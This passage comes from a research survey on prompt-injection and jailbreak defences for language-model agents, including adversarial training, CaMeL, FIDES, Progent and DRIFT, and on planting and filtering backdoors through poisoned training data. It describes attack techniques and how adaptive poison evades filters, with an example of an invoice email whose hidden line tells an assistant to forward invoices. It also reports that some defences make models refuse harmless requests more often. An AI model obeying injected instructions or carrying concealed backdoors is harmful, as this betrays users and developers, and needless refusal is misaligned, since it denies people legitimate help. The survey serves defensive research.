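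The effectiveness of the training prompts mattered more than their number. When Hu and colleagues trained on one effective prompt per request, diffusion prompts still succeeded 54% of the time. With 16 effective prompts, the rate fell to 22%, but with the 16 least effective prompts it was 61%, higher than with a single effective one.

They also prove that if the loss never exceeds *M*, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones by at most ε on average, the average loss on the two kinds of prompt differs by at most 2*M*ε. They assume a value of ε exists but do not measure it. The bound also concerns the average over prompts people would naturally write, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one.

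### Attackers that learn

The main alternative to attacking a model's internals is to train a second language model to write attacks. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for this, the attacker writes a group of attacks on the same task and the developer runs them all. Each attack gets a reward *r*, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and an *advantage*

*A* = (*r* − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely. If two attacks out of eight succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a success used a new technique. An attacker that finds one reliable trick therefore earns the most by repeating it, a problem called *mode collapse*.

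In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft alternately trained an attacker and a defender, Qwen2.5-7B, switching every ten steps so that each kept adapting to the other. (OpenAI's GPT-Red also learns through self-play.) Training cut the success rate of HarmBench's harmful requests from 18.8% to 4.7%. For "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which people had written and shared online, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%.

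Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the result was weaker because the attacker had settled on a few ways of framing its requests. They tried two methods to keep its word choice more random, but neither restored real variety, because an attacker can vary its wording while using the same trick. The attacker's strength also mattered. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker instead of a 14-billion-parameter one, the HarmBench rate after training was 8.1%. When the attacker started without training of its own, the defender learned to deflect its weak attempts and ended up less robust.

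Collapse may not be inevitable in this kind of training. AdvGame, an earlier method that also trains an attacker and defender together but with a different learning rule, reduced the "Do Anything Now" rate to 10.3%, though its defender also refused harmless requests more often.

### Many attacks, few techniques

Training a model against a narrow range of attacks can make it more vulnerable to another kind. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on a mixture of fixed injections and injections written by RL-Hammer, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer's attacks mostly used two templates. After training, a family of injections that was not in the training data succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%, or about 21 more cases out of 420.

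This result compares the trained model with the undefended one, so it does not isolate the effect of adding RL-Hammer's attacks. After training, the average success rate across all the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The model remained vulnerable to the kinds of attack that had few training examples.

He and colleagues then trained the model to reason before each action about whether the action followed from the user's request. The success rate of the unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.19%, and that of the adaptive search fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. This improvement is larger than many that researchers have obtained by changing the attacks. The user's request is a good reference point because someone who writes an injection cannot change it.

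The same four researchers compared attack generators more directly in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), released that November. They ran RL-Hammer and a rival tool, PISmith, against undefended models on 560 pairs of user and attacker tasks. PISmith broke Qwen3-4B on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. They then trained separate copies of the model on the two collections and tested each copy on 40 pairs from AgentDojo.

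The table gives the highest success rate among three attacks that were not used in training: one fixed attack and two adaptive searches of about 250 attempts each. In the "fine-tuning" columns, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken when no injection was present. In the other columns, reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

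| Source of training attacks | Attacks collected (Qwen, Llama) | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282, 1,671 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132, 1,783 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE's attacker | 8,299, 2,112 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

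PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave a worse result in three of the four comparisons. The 20-point gap on Qwen3-4B is eight tasks out of 40, and the other gaps are one or two tasks, so chance could explain much of the pattern. It is safer to conclude that thousands of extra attacks brought no reliable benefit than that they did harm.

The researchers attribute this to both tools reusing the same few techniques. To measure the reuse, they had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the assistant, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm called *dictionary learning* then reduced the descriptions to a short list of techniques that can combine to explain the rest. Another language model rated how fully the list explained a new attack, from 0 to 1.

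The techniques in RL-Hammer's growing collection never explained more than a small part of an unseen family of attacks that forge chat markers. The score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the early rounds.

PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward of 1 − *E* for each successful attack, where *E* is this score. The developer rebuilds the list at regular intervals, so a new technique stops earning the bonus once the attacker has used it. The score on the unseen family rose to about 0.60, and models trained on the resulting attacks did best in all four comparisons. But this attacker also produced the most attacks, and nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgement. He and colleagues accept that they have not shown that low coverage is the only cause.

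The earlier study by He and colleagues offers weaker support. They trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each of five successive phases. Success on an unseen family fell from 50.0% to 20.0% with a reward for variety and rose from 20.0% to 25.0% without one. However, the two runs ended only five percentage points apart.

After training with the complete PIPETTE method, the two adaptive searches succeeded on between 0% and 10% of tasks against Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. The largest change was on GPT-OSS-20B, where one search's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10.0%. The method combines varied attacks with training in reasoning and a more detailed reward, so these results overstate the effect of varied attacks alone.

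PIPETTE also falls short of adversarial training in the strict sense, because its attacker works only against the original model and the defender then trains on the finished collection of attacks. Any weakness that appears during that training goes unnoticed. A second round may be hard to start, because the attacker would seldom succeed against the hardened model and would have little to learn from.

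### Recombining known techniques

PIPETTE's list of techniques adapts an idea from jailbreak research. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old skills, such as inventing an academic purpose for a request. If so, a developer can prepare for future attacks by training models on new combinations of skills that attackers have already used.

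*Adversarial Déjà Vu* extracted 16,901 descriptions of attack skills from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. According to its project page, it reduced the descriptions from attacks before 15 August 2024 to about 397 basic skills and tested how well these explained the later attacks. Explaining a typical new skill took only five to seven of the basic ones. The explanations improved as more of the earlier attacks were included, then levelled off, which suggests that truly new skills had become rare.

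Dabas and colleagues' method, *skill-composition training*, rewrites harmful requests using several of these skills at once and trains the model on the rewritten requests. On Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, it reduced harmful answers to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several messages, while keeping unnecessary refusals low. The trained Llama model resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini. They also found that covering more skills helped more than adding examples of the same ones, which agrees with the PIPETTE results.

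The date cutoff makes this a better test than a random split because a developer would also encounter the attacks in date order. But the later attacks were at most about three months newer, and researchers in this area read each other's work, so the later attacks may resemble the earlier ones. Explaining an attack afterwards is also much easier than building a defence that stops it.

### Transfer between families of attack

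Other experiments show where transfer stops. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, studied Laya, a small model that reads a text such as a support ticket and picks one of several listed options. They sorted attacks into families and kept some families out of training. Each version trained on 2,818 ordinary examples and 761 extra ones. The extra examples were plain copies for the control, and contained attacks from one or more families for the other versions.

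Training on simple commands to choose a certain option worked well against attacks that add other kinds of sentences, including fake chat markup and false claims that a reviewer had confirmed the answer. The success rate of these attacks fell by 30.0 percentage points, from 34.3%. The same training reduced the success rate of attacks that insert invisible characters or replace letters with look-alikes by only 2.2 points, from 34.7%. Training on character noise reduced it by only 3.7 points. Training on irrelevant boilerplate, which contained no instructions, still cut the success rate of the sentence attacks by 15.8 points, so some of the benefit may come from learning to ignore added text.

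Khan and P also wrote a filter based on the known attacks they used for training, and finalised its code before seeing any results on the held-out families. The filter cut the success rate of the attacks it was built from by 72%, but that of new sentence attacks by only 27%. Training on the same known attacks generalised far better to new sentence attacks, cutting their success rate by about 90%, from 33.4% to 3.4%. Few studies compare a patch with training on the same attacks.

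Ordinary code worked better against character tricks. A second filter, which converts unusual characters to standard ones, reduced the success rate of these attacks from 34.9% to 1.5%. Khan and P wrote the filter with the held-out attack families in mind, so this result is not a test on unseen attacks. Still, developers don't need to train a model to handle invisible characters if a program can delete them.

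After training on all four known families, a typical held-out string worked on about 5% of items, but an attacker who could try 34 of them on each item and keep the best succeeded on 58%. If each string had independently had a 5% chance of working on each item, the attacker would have succeeded on more than 80%, so the successes were concentrated on certain items. All 34 strings were handwritten, and an attacker who optimised new ones might do better.

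Laya does not write text, and Khan and P used synthetic data, so their percentages may not apply to chatbots. Tamber and colleagues found a similar boundary in three other kinds of model. Two find and rank passages for a search engine, and the third, *reward models*, grade a chatbot's answers during training. An attack on a ranking model succeeds if it wrongly raises a passage's score, so the test does not require judging whether text is harmful.

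In one test, the attacker inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage. An ordinary reranker, a model that reorders search results, gave the altered passage a higher score 21.1% of the time. The rate was 23.0% after training on misspellings and word swaps, 20.1% after training on embedding attacks, and 0.20% after training on inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences did not help against small edits. An attacker who could keep misspelling and swapping words succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% before that training.

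Reward models were an exception, since training them on inserted sentences also made them harder to fool with small edits. Training on several kinds of attack together gave the broadest protection. For the reranker, the success rate of inserted-sentence attacks fell to 0.32%, and attackers using small edits needed an average of 273 rounds, up from 122. These attackers still succeeded in 80.8% of cases when allowed up to 512 rounds.

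### Refusals and task success

The experiments on jailbreaks show the clearest drawback of adversarial training. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, every method that attacked embeddings or activations reduced Llama's score on harmless requests from 66.0% to about 45%. On Qwen2.5-14B, distributional training reduced the score from 74.8% to 46.4%. Some of the robustness therefore comes from the model refusing more requests of all kinds. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the extra refusals.

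Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided most of this by mixing harmless requests into the training and rewarding useful answers to them. Their best defender answered 93.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 95.6% before training. On a second set, of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, the figure fell from 99.2% to 88.8%.

An agent should seldom respond to an injection by refusing, because the user still wants the task done. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40.21% to 15.46%. Its attack success rate after fine-tuning was 15.0%, but this may be partly because the model had become worse at completing any task, including the attacker's.

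He et al. argue that a single reward for a whole task trains models poorly, because a model that ignores the prompt injection but gives up halfway gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker. They instead reward each word separately. During training, they calculate how likely the model would be to write the word if a note told it to ignore the injection, and how likely if a note told it to obey. Words that are more likely with the first note earn a higher reward.

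With this change, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.82% without it and 61.86% for the undefended model. The change added only four completed tasks out of 97, but this suggests that robustness need not make an agent less useful. Tamber and colleagues also found little or no loss in their scoring models, and Khan and P measured an accuracy loss of at most two points. Both studies used models that choose or score and cannot refuse.

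### Fixed and adaptive tests

Tests that use only fixed attacks can rank trained defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* compares two ways of teaching a model to treat a prompt with an injection like the same prompt without one. One trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and the other trains it to have the same activations at the last few tokens before the answer begins.

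On GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed injections succeeded 4.4% of the time against the version trained on answers and 29.6% of the time against the version trained on activations. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each version, which succeeded 57.4% of the time against the version trained on answers and 37.0% of the time against the one trained on activations. Training on activations also did better against trained attackers on three of the other four models, though neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B-it against injections.

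In the PIPETTE experiments, fixed attacks could not distinguish between two defences. On Qwen3.6-27B, they succeeded 0.52% of the time against SecOPD, an earlier trained defence, and 0.48% against PIPETTE. An adaptive search succeeded on 30.0% of tasks against SecOPD and 5.0% against PIPETTE. That search used a 4-billion-parameter model to write its attacks, and the results of Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a stronger attacker would find more successful attacks. The earlier method of He and colleagues kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, again on small models.

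Hu and colleagues ran attacks that search against each trained model, but did not design any to defeat their method. Bullwinkel and colleagues used an adaptive attacker only in training and tested the finished defender on fixed benchmarks, so their low HarmBench figure may be too optimistic.

Tamber and colleagues searched for edits against every version of their scoring models. They also tested reward models against a chatbot in training, which acts as an adaptive attacker although nobody programmed it to attack. The chatbot keeps adjusting its answers to raise its score, and will exploit any flaw in the grading. When they trained chatbots with robust and ordinary reward models, a language-model judge preferred the answers from the robust version in about 46% of comparisons and those from the ordinary version in about 43%. The robust reward models resisted this kind of attack, but the gain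 was small.

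## Designs that keep untrusted text from steering an agent

Training makes a model harder to fool, but adaptive attackers still fooled most of the trained models. Structural defences instead limit what a fooled model can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer a reliable guarantee, so each of their six designs gives up some generality.

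| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it sits in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any data | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Distort the answer for its own document |
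| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and a model with tools handles the answer without seeing it | Corrupt the answer |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before any data arrives | Corrupt values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step only |

The last pattern protects against malicious text in the user's own prompt. The others mainly concern documents, emails and web pages.

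### An email request in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds security labels. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to send Anna the total from the latest invoice, and the invoice email has a hidden line telling the assistant to forward all invoices to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

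1. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but nothing from the inbox. It writes a short program that finds the latest invoice, asks a second model for the total and sends the answer to Anna.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text with its source and the people allowed to see it.
3. The second model reads the email and returns a total. It has no tools, so if the hidden line fools it, it can return a wrong answer but cannot send anything.
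4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable and carries the email's label over to it. The planning model never sees the answer.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. The user chose Anna as the recipient, so the recipient is trusted. The policy also has to allow Anna to see information from this email.

The hidden line cannot add a second message, because the planning model finished the program before anything opened the invoice.

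The policy check matters more if the user asks the assistant to send the total to the address in the invoice. The program is still fixed, but the attacker now controls the recipient. The address is labelled untrusted, so a strict policy would refuse the call.

A plan can let an attacker control which tools the agent calls. One banking task in AgentDojo asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on this task, the planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool named in the file. With the policy checks switched off, injections succeeded in two trials.

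Because CaMeL tracks labels while the program runs, its planning model must write in a subset of Python that doesn't allow recursion or defining new functions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an alternative called TACIT, in which a compiler checks the agent's code for leaks before the code runs.

### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planning model work one step at a time. Each piece of data has one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it.

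Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call, using two basic policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it.
- The agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

The second policy does not stop an injection from causing an action, but it limits what the action can leak.

Applied naively, the first policy would make an agent nearly useless, because once the planning model had read one untrusted email, all its later decisions would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides part of a tool's result in a variable if reading that part would make the conversation less trusted. The planning model can still read the trusted parts and pass the variable to other tools.

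In some tasks, the agent's next step depends on untrusted text. For example, a user might ask it to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can have an isolated model without tools answer only yes or no, and let the planning model see that answer. The isolated model then extracts the meeting details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool. The yes or no cannot carry new instructions to the planning model, but an attacker can still cause a false calendar entry. The developer has to decide that this much influence is acceptable. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

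### Rules that change during a task

A permission system checks an agent's tool calls from outside, without changing the agent. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code then blocks any call the rules don't allow.

The rules sometimes have to change. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed, the first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The list then asks for a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service, which requires more tools. Progent has a language model propose new rules *P′* to replace the old rules *P*, and a logic solver checks whether

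*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

where *A* is the set of tool calls that the rules allow. If the new rules allow nothing extra, they take effect at once. Otherwise somebody has to approve them. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if an injection fools the model that writes the rules.

Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. To imitate a careless user, that test automatically approved every expansion of Progent's rules, so the result does not depend on the approval step. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which makes human review fairly practical. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may cause Progent to loosen its rules. The approval step prevents this only if the reviewer notices that a change is unsafe.

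*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the decisions to models. A planning model lists the expected tool calls and their arguments before the agent reads anything. If the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT allows calls that only read data, and a model judges whether any other call fits the user's request. Another model checks tool results for instructions that conflict with the request, and a program masks them.

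Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The fixed plan cut attack success from 30.7% to 2.1%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 63.6% to 43.2%. Allowing departures from the plan raised task completion to 58.5% and attack success to 5.4%. Masking then reduced attack success to 1.4%, with 57.3% of tasks completed. DRIFT recovers most of the lost usefulness but offers no proof of security, because an attacker might fool the models that make its decisions.

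### Results on AgentDojo

The table shows how often agents completed the user's task while under attack, and how often the attack succeeded. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o. The task completion rates for GPT-4o are averages over AgentDojo's four settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack.

| Defence | Agent's model | User tasks completed | Successful attacks |
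|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 35.4% | 0.0% |
| Progent | GPT-4o-mini | 45.6% | 9.4% |
| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| None | GPT-4o | 72.0% | 152 injections |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 50.2% | 0 injections |

The two designs that enforce fixed policies on labelled data stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks. CaMeL also used about seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while Progent and DRIFT used about three times as many.

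The GPT-4o-mini results come from DRIFT's inventors, who had a reason to favour their own system. Progent's 9.4% is well above the 1.0% in its own paper, perhaps because of the weaker model or a different version of Progent. *The LLMbda Calculus* supports the CaMeL result. In its reruns with policy checks on, CaMeL also blocked every attack, and task completion collapsed.

The zero for FIDES is weaker evidence than it seems because Costa and colleagues knew in advance where the attacks would be. They labelled a data field untrusted if any of AgentDojo's injections appeared in it. The test therefore shows that the policy checks work when the labels are right, but not how well a company could label its own data. When Costa and colleagues turned off the checks, which rely on those labels, 21 injections succeeded.

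Fixed plans work less well on longer tasks. Li and colleagues found that success under a fixed policy dropped sharply once a task needed three or more tool calls. CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark. All the other defences tested there also did poorly, so strong results on AgentDojo may be a poor guide to performance on messier tasks.

Damianakis and Psounis tested Progent, DRIFT and a third system, *ROPE* (2026), which enforces rules based on where data came from. All three had kept the success rate of the adaptive attack in *AutoDojo* (2026) below 10%. Damianakis and Psounis replayed injections that had worked on an undefended agent using Qwen3.6-35B, running each one once with each defence in place. Across the 351 scenarios that all three systems supported, 7.7% of the injections succeeded again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. The defences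 also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

These results are encouraging because every injection had already worked against the model alone. But Damianakis and Psounis did not adapt the injections to the defences, and an attacker who did would probably succeed more often. Some attacks may also have failed only because the defences made the agent worse at finishing any task. They left out CaMeL because its protection does not depend on an injection's wording, so rewording injections cannot test it.

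### What the guarantees leave out

The proof for FIDES covers a property called *explicit secrecy*. Let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls an agent made. If two sets of stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, differ only in their secrets, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must look the same to an outsider. The agent therefore cannot copy a secret into a message that outsiders can read. (The certificates for image classifiers, by contrast, guarantee that the answer itself stays the same.)

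An outsider may still learn something by seeing which calls the agent made. If an assistant writes to a supplier only when the budget exceeds a certain amount, the supplier can infer from receiving a message that the budget is above that amount, whatever the message says. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean banning almost every visible action after the agent had read a secret. Their proof also does not cover side channels such as timing and network packet length.

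Real software can fall short of its design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, discusses two criticisms from *The LLMbda Calculus*. CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies between values, and its procedure for retrying failed programs leaks information. The multi-agent version has the first fault too.

Even a perfect implementation of these designs can give wrong answers. An email can make the isolated model return an empty summary, and the agent will deliver it through an approved channel. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a corrupted draft could also carry a new injection to the user's coworkers. Progent does not cover attacks that only change what the agent writes, or that make it choose one legitimate product over another.

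The policies are another weak point. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL depends on a trustworthy request and correct policies, and that several permitted transfers of data may combine into a harmful one. Labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues identify an email's readers from its address fields, which omit anyone it was later forwarded to. They also suggest that a system could mark a document as trusted after an injection detector has passed it. That would allow more tasks, but anyone who fooled the detector would get around the guarantee.

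A stricter policy can block legitimate tasks as well as attacks. Suppose a user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender requests, using other recent messages. A rule that only the original recipients may see those messages stops an attacker from extracting secrets this way, but it also stops the assistant from answering an honest customer. The user could approve each exception, though people who see many such requests may start approving them without reading them.

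Some tasks require the agent to follow untrusted text. If the user asks the agent to pay according to a document that an attacker controls, the agent does what the user asked by making the payment the attacker specified. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems fail on the same few cases and suggests that this is a limit of the whole approach.

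A safe plan also depends on safe tools. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) points out that a tool call can pass every check on its name and arguments and still steal the user's cloud credentials when it runs. The operating system has to prevent that, for example by denying the tool access to the credentials file.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they have to look at untrusted content to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. A fake cookie notice still fooled the adapted agents, and having additional models check the screen did not reliably help. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, while a FIDES version added 29.6 times because it called the planning model again at every step.

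### Replacing the model

A guarantee enforced outside the model should still hold when the model changes, because the enforcing code checks only labels and tool calls. The proof for FIDES allows the language model to be any function from a conversation to a reply or tool call, so a company can replace the model without redoing the proof, as long as the tools, labels and policies stay the same. The agent's usefulness may still change. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

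Several tests support this expectation. *The LLMbda Calculus* ran CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5, a newer model than those CaMeL was built with, and the policy checks still blocked every attack. Progent and DRIFT have less reason to carry over because they use models to write or judge their rules, but they also did well. DRIFT kept attack success below 10% with each of four models, and cut it from 51.7% to 1.7% with GPT-4o. With Progent, attack success stayed below 5% whichever model wrote the rules. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the agent, Progent cut attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%.

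All of these tests changed the model and kept the benchmark the same. None followed one product through upgrades that also added new tools, which could bypass the protection.

### Separating instructions from data inside the model

If a model could reliably tell instructions from data, an agent would not need most of these restrictions. StruQ and SecAlign aim for this by putting instructions and data in separate fields and training the model to treat them differently. Instructional Segment Embedding marks each token's internal representation to show which part of the input the token came from. Costa and colleagues class all three as heuristic because the model still has to learn to keep instructions and data separate, with no guarantee that it will.

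Damianakis and Psounis cite evidence that a model can represent an injection written in the user's style as the user's own text, even inside tags that mark it as a tool's output. The more strongly the model does this, the more likely the attack is to succeed, which helps explain why the boundary between trusted and untrusted text fails.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) compared the two approaches on an agent that used Llama-3.1-8B and had access to a secret. The attacks presented leaking the secret as an ordinary part of the task. With SecAlign, the agent still leaked it in 32.5% of cases. In a simplified version of CaMeL's design, the model that read the attacker's text never had the secret and so could not leak it, but the planning model still leaked it once in 100 cases.

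Training can still be a useful first layer. Shi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against an agent using Meta-SecAlign alone, and 0.3% of the time with Progent added. But those were benchmark attacks, and adaptive attacks had already broken Meta-SecAlign. A company that combines the two should therefore choose permissions it would accept even if the training failed completely.

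## Experiments on poisoned training data and backdoors

The defences tested so far deal with attacks on a finished model. A poisoner acts earlier by corrupting the training data, and the developer then installs the fault by training on it. Developers who train a model against evasion attacks generate the attacks themselves and know the right answer to each one. They don't know which examples in poisoned data are false, so a model that fits its training data well also learns the backdoor.

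Defenders have one advantage against data poisoning because they act after the attacker. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Most fixes for backdoors rely on this kind of inspection.

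### Planting a backdoor

Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and added them to the training set. They tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of digits with the bright pixel.

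In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The buyer's retraining on Swedish signs left the layer with these neurons unchanged, which helps explain why the backdoor survived. An attacker who controls the model can also strengthen the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20, accuracy on marked Swedish signs fell by another 16.5 percentage points, to 45.1%, while accuracy on clean ones fell by 6.6 points, to 68.3%. Most later experiments assume a weaker attacker, who can add or alter training examples but cannot alter the model directly.

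### Filtering suspicious examples

The best-known filter comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the network's internal representations of the training images with that label, and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
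4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The trigger predicts the false label perfectly, so the network learns to weight it heavily, which separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. The same calculation on raw pixels does not separate them. Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the squared distance between the averages of the two groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the images with that label and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. The averages must therefore be about 11σ apart if 5% of those images are poisoned and about 24σ apart if 1% are, so the guarantee weakens as the attacker uses less poison.

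On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify more than 90% of test images with the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, because the filter removes one and a half times that many.

*Activation clustering*, another early filter, groups the same kind of internal representations and checks whether any label's examples form two separate groups. Both filters rely on poisoned examples having different internal representations from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. In most tests the filter found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800, even though the researchers had specified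 which class to search.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed poison to blend in with clean data. They put the trigger on a set of images but gave only some of them the false label, so the network had to combine the trigger with the content of the picture. Because this weakens the backdoor, they compensated by using faint or partial triggers in the training data and saving the full trigger for the attack. Different poisoned images contained different parts of the trigger, which kept them from forming a cluster.

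The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 150 falsely labelled images. Each cell gives the share of these images that the filter removed, followed by the attack success rate after retraining. SCAn and SPECTRE are filters from 2021 whose inventors had reported nearly perfect detection.

| Filter | Ordinary patch trigger | Adaptive patch trigger | Adaptive blended trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% success | 97.5% success | 76.5% success |
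| Spectral signatures | 98.0% removed, 1.3% success | 10.0%, 93.1% | 13.3%, 62.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100.0%, 1.1% | 0.0%, 97.5% | 0.0%, 76.0% |
| SCAn | 99.1%, 1.0% | 0.0%, 97.5% | 0.0%, 78.2% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0%, 0.8% | 0.0%, 94.8% | 6.9%, 69.0% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in all six older attacks that Qi and colleagues tried, so testing it on known attacks would have made it look nearly perfect. The attackers never controlled the training or saw the finished network. When the blended attack was run without the correctly labelled decoys, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison and cut the attack's success rate to 9.1%.

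The new attacks have limits. With 1,000 falsely labelled images, the trigger became common enough for the filters to start finding it. Even with 150, someone who already knew which images were poisoned could detect a small difference between the poisoned and clean groups. A better filter might catch this poison, but an attacker could then adapt to that filter. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) note in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that attackers can try to minimise any measure of abnormality a filter uses.

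### Repairing a trained model

A developer can also train on the suspect data and then try to repair the trained network. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network give that label to any image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern is probably a trigger, and the developer can train the network to ignore it. The search assumes a small, fixed pattern that leads to one label, so a trigger spread thinly over the whole image is harder to find.

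*Fine-pruning* removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since some of them may serve only the backdoor, and then trains the network further on clean data. Geiping and colleagues point out that an attacker can design poison that activates the same neurons as clean images. They add that the further training needs a lot of trusted data, which may be hard to obtain after a breach.

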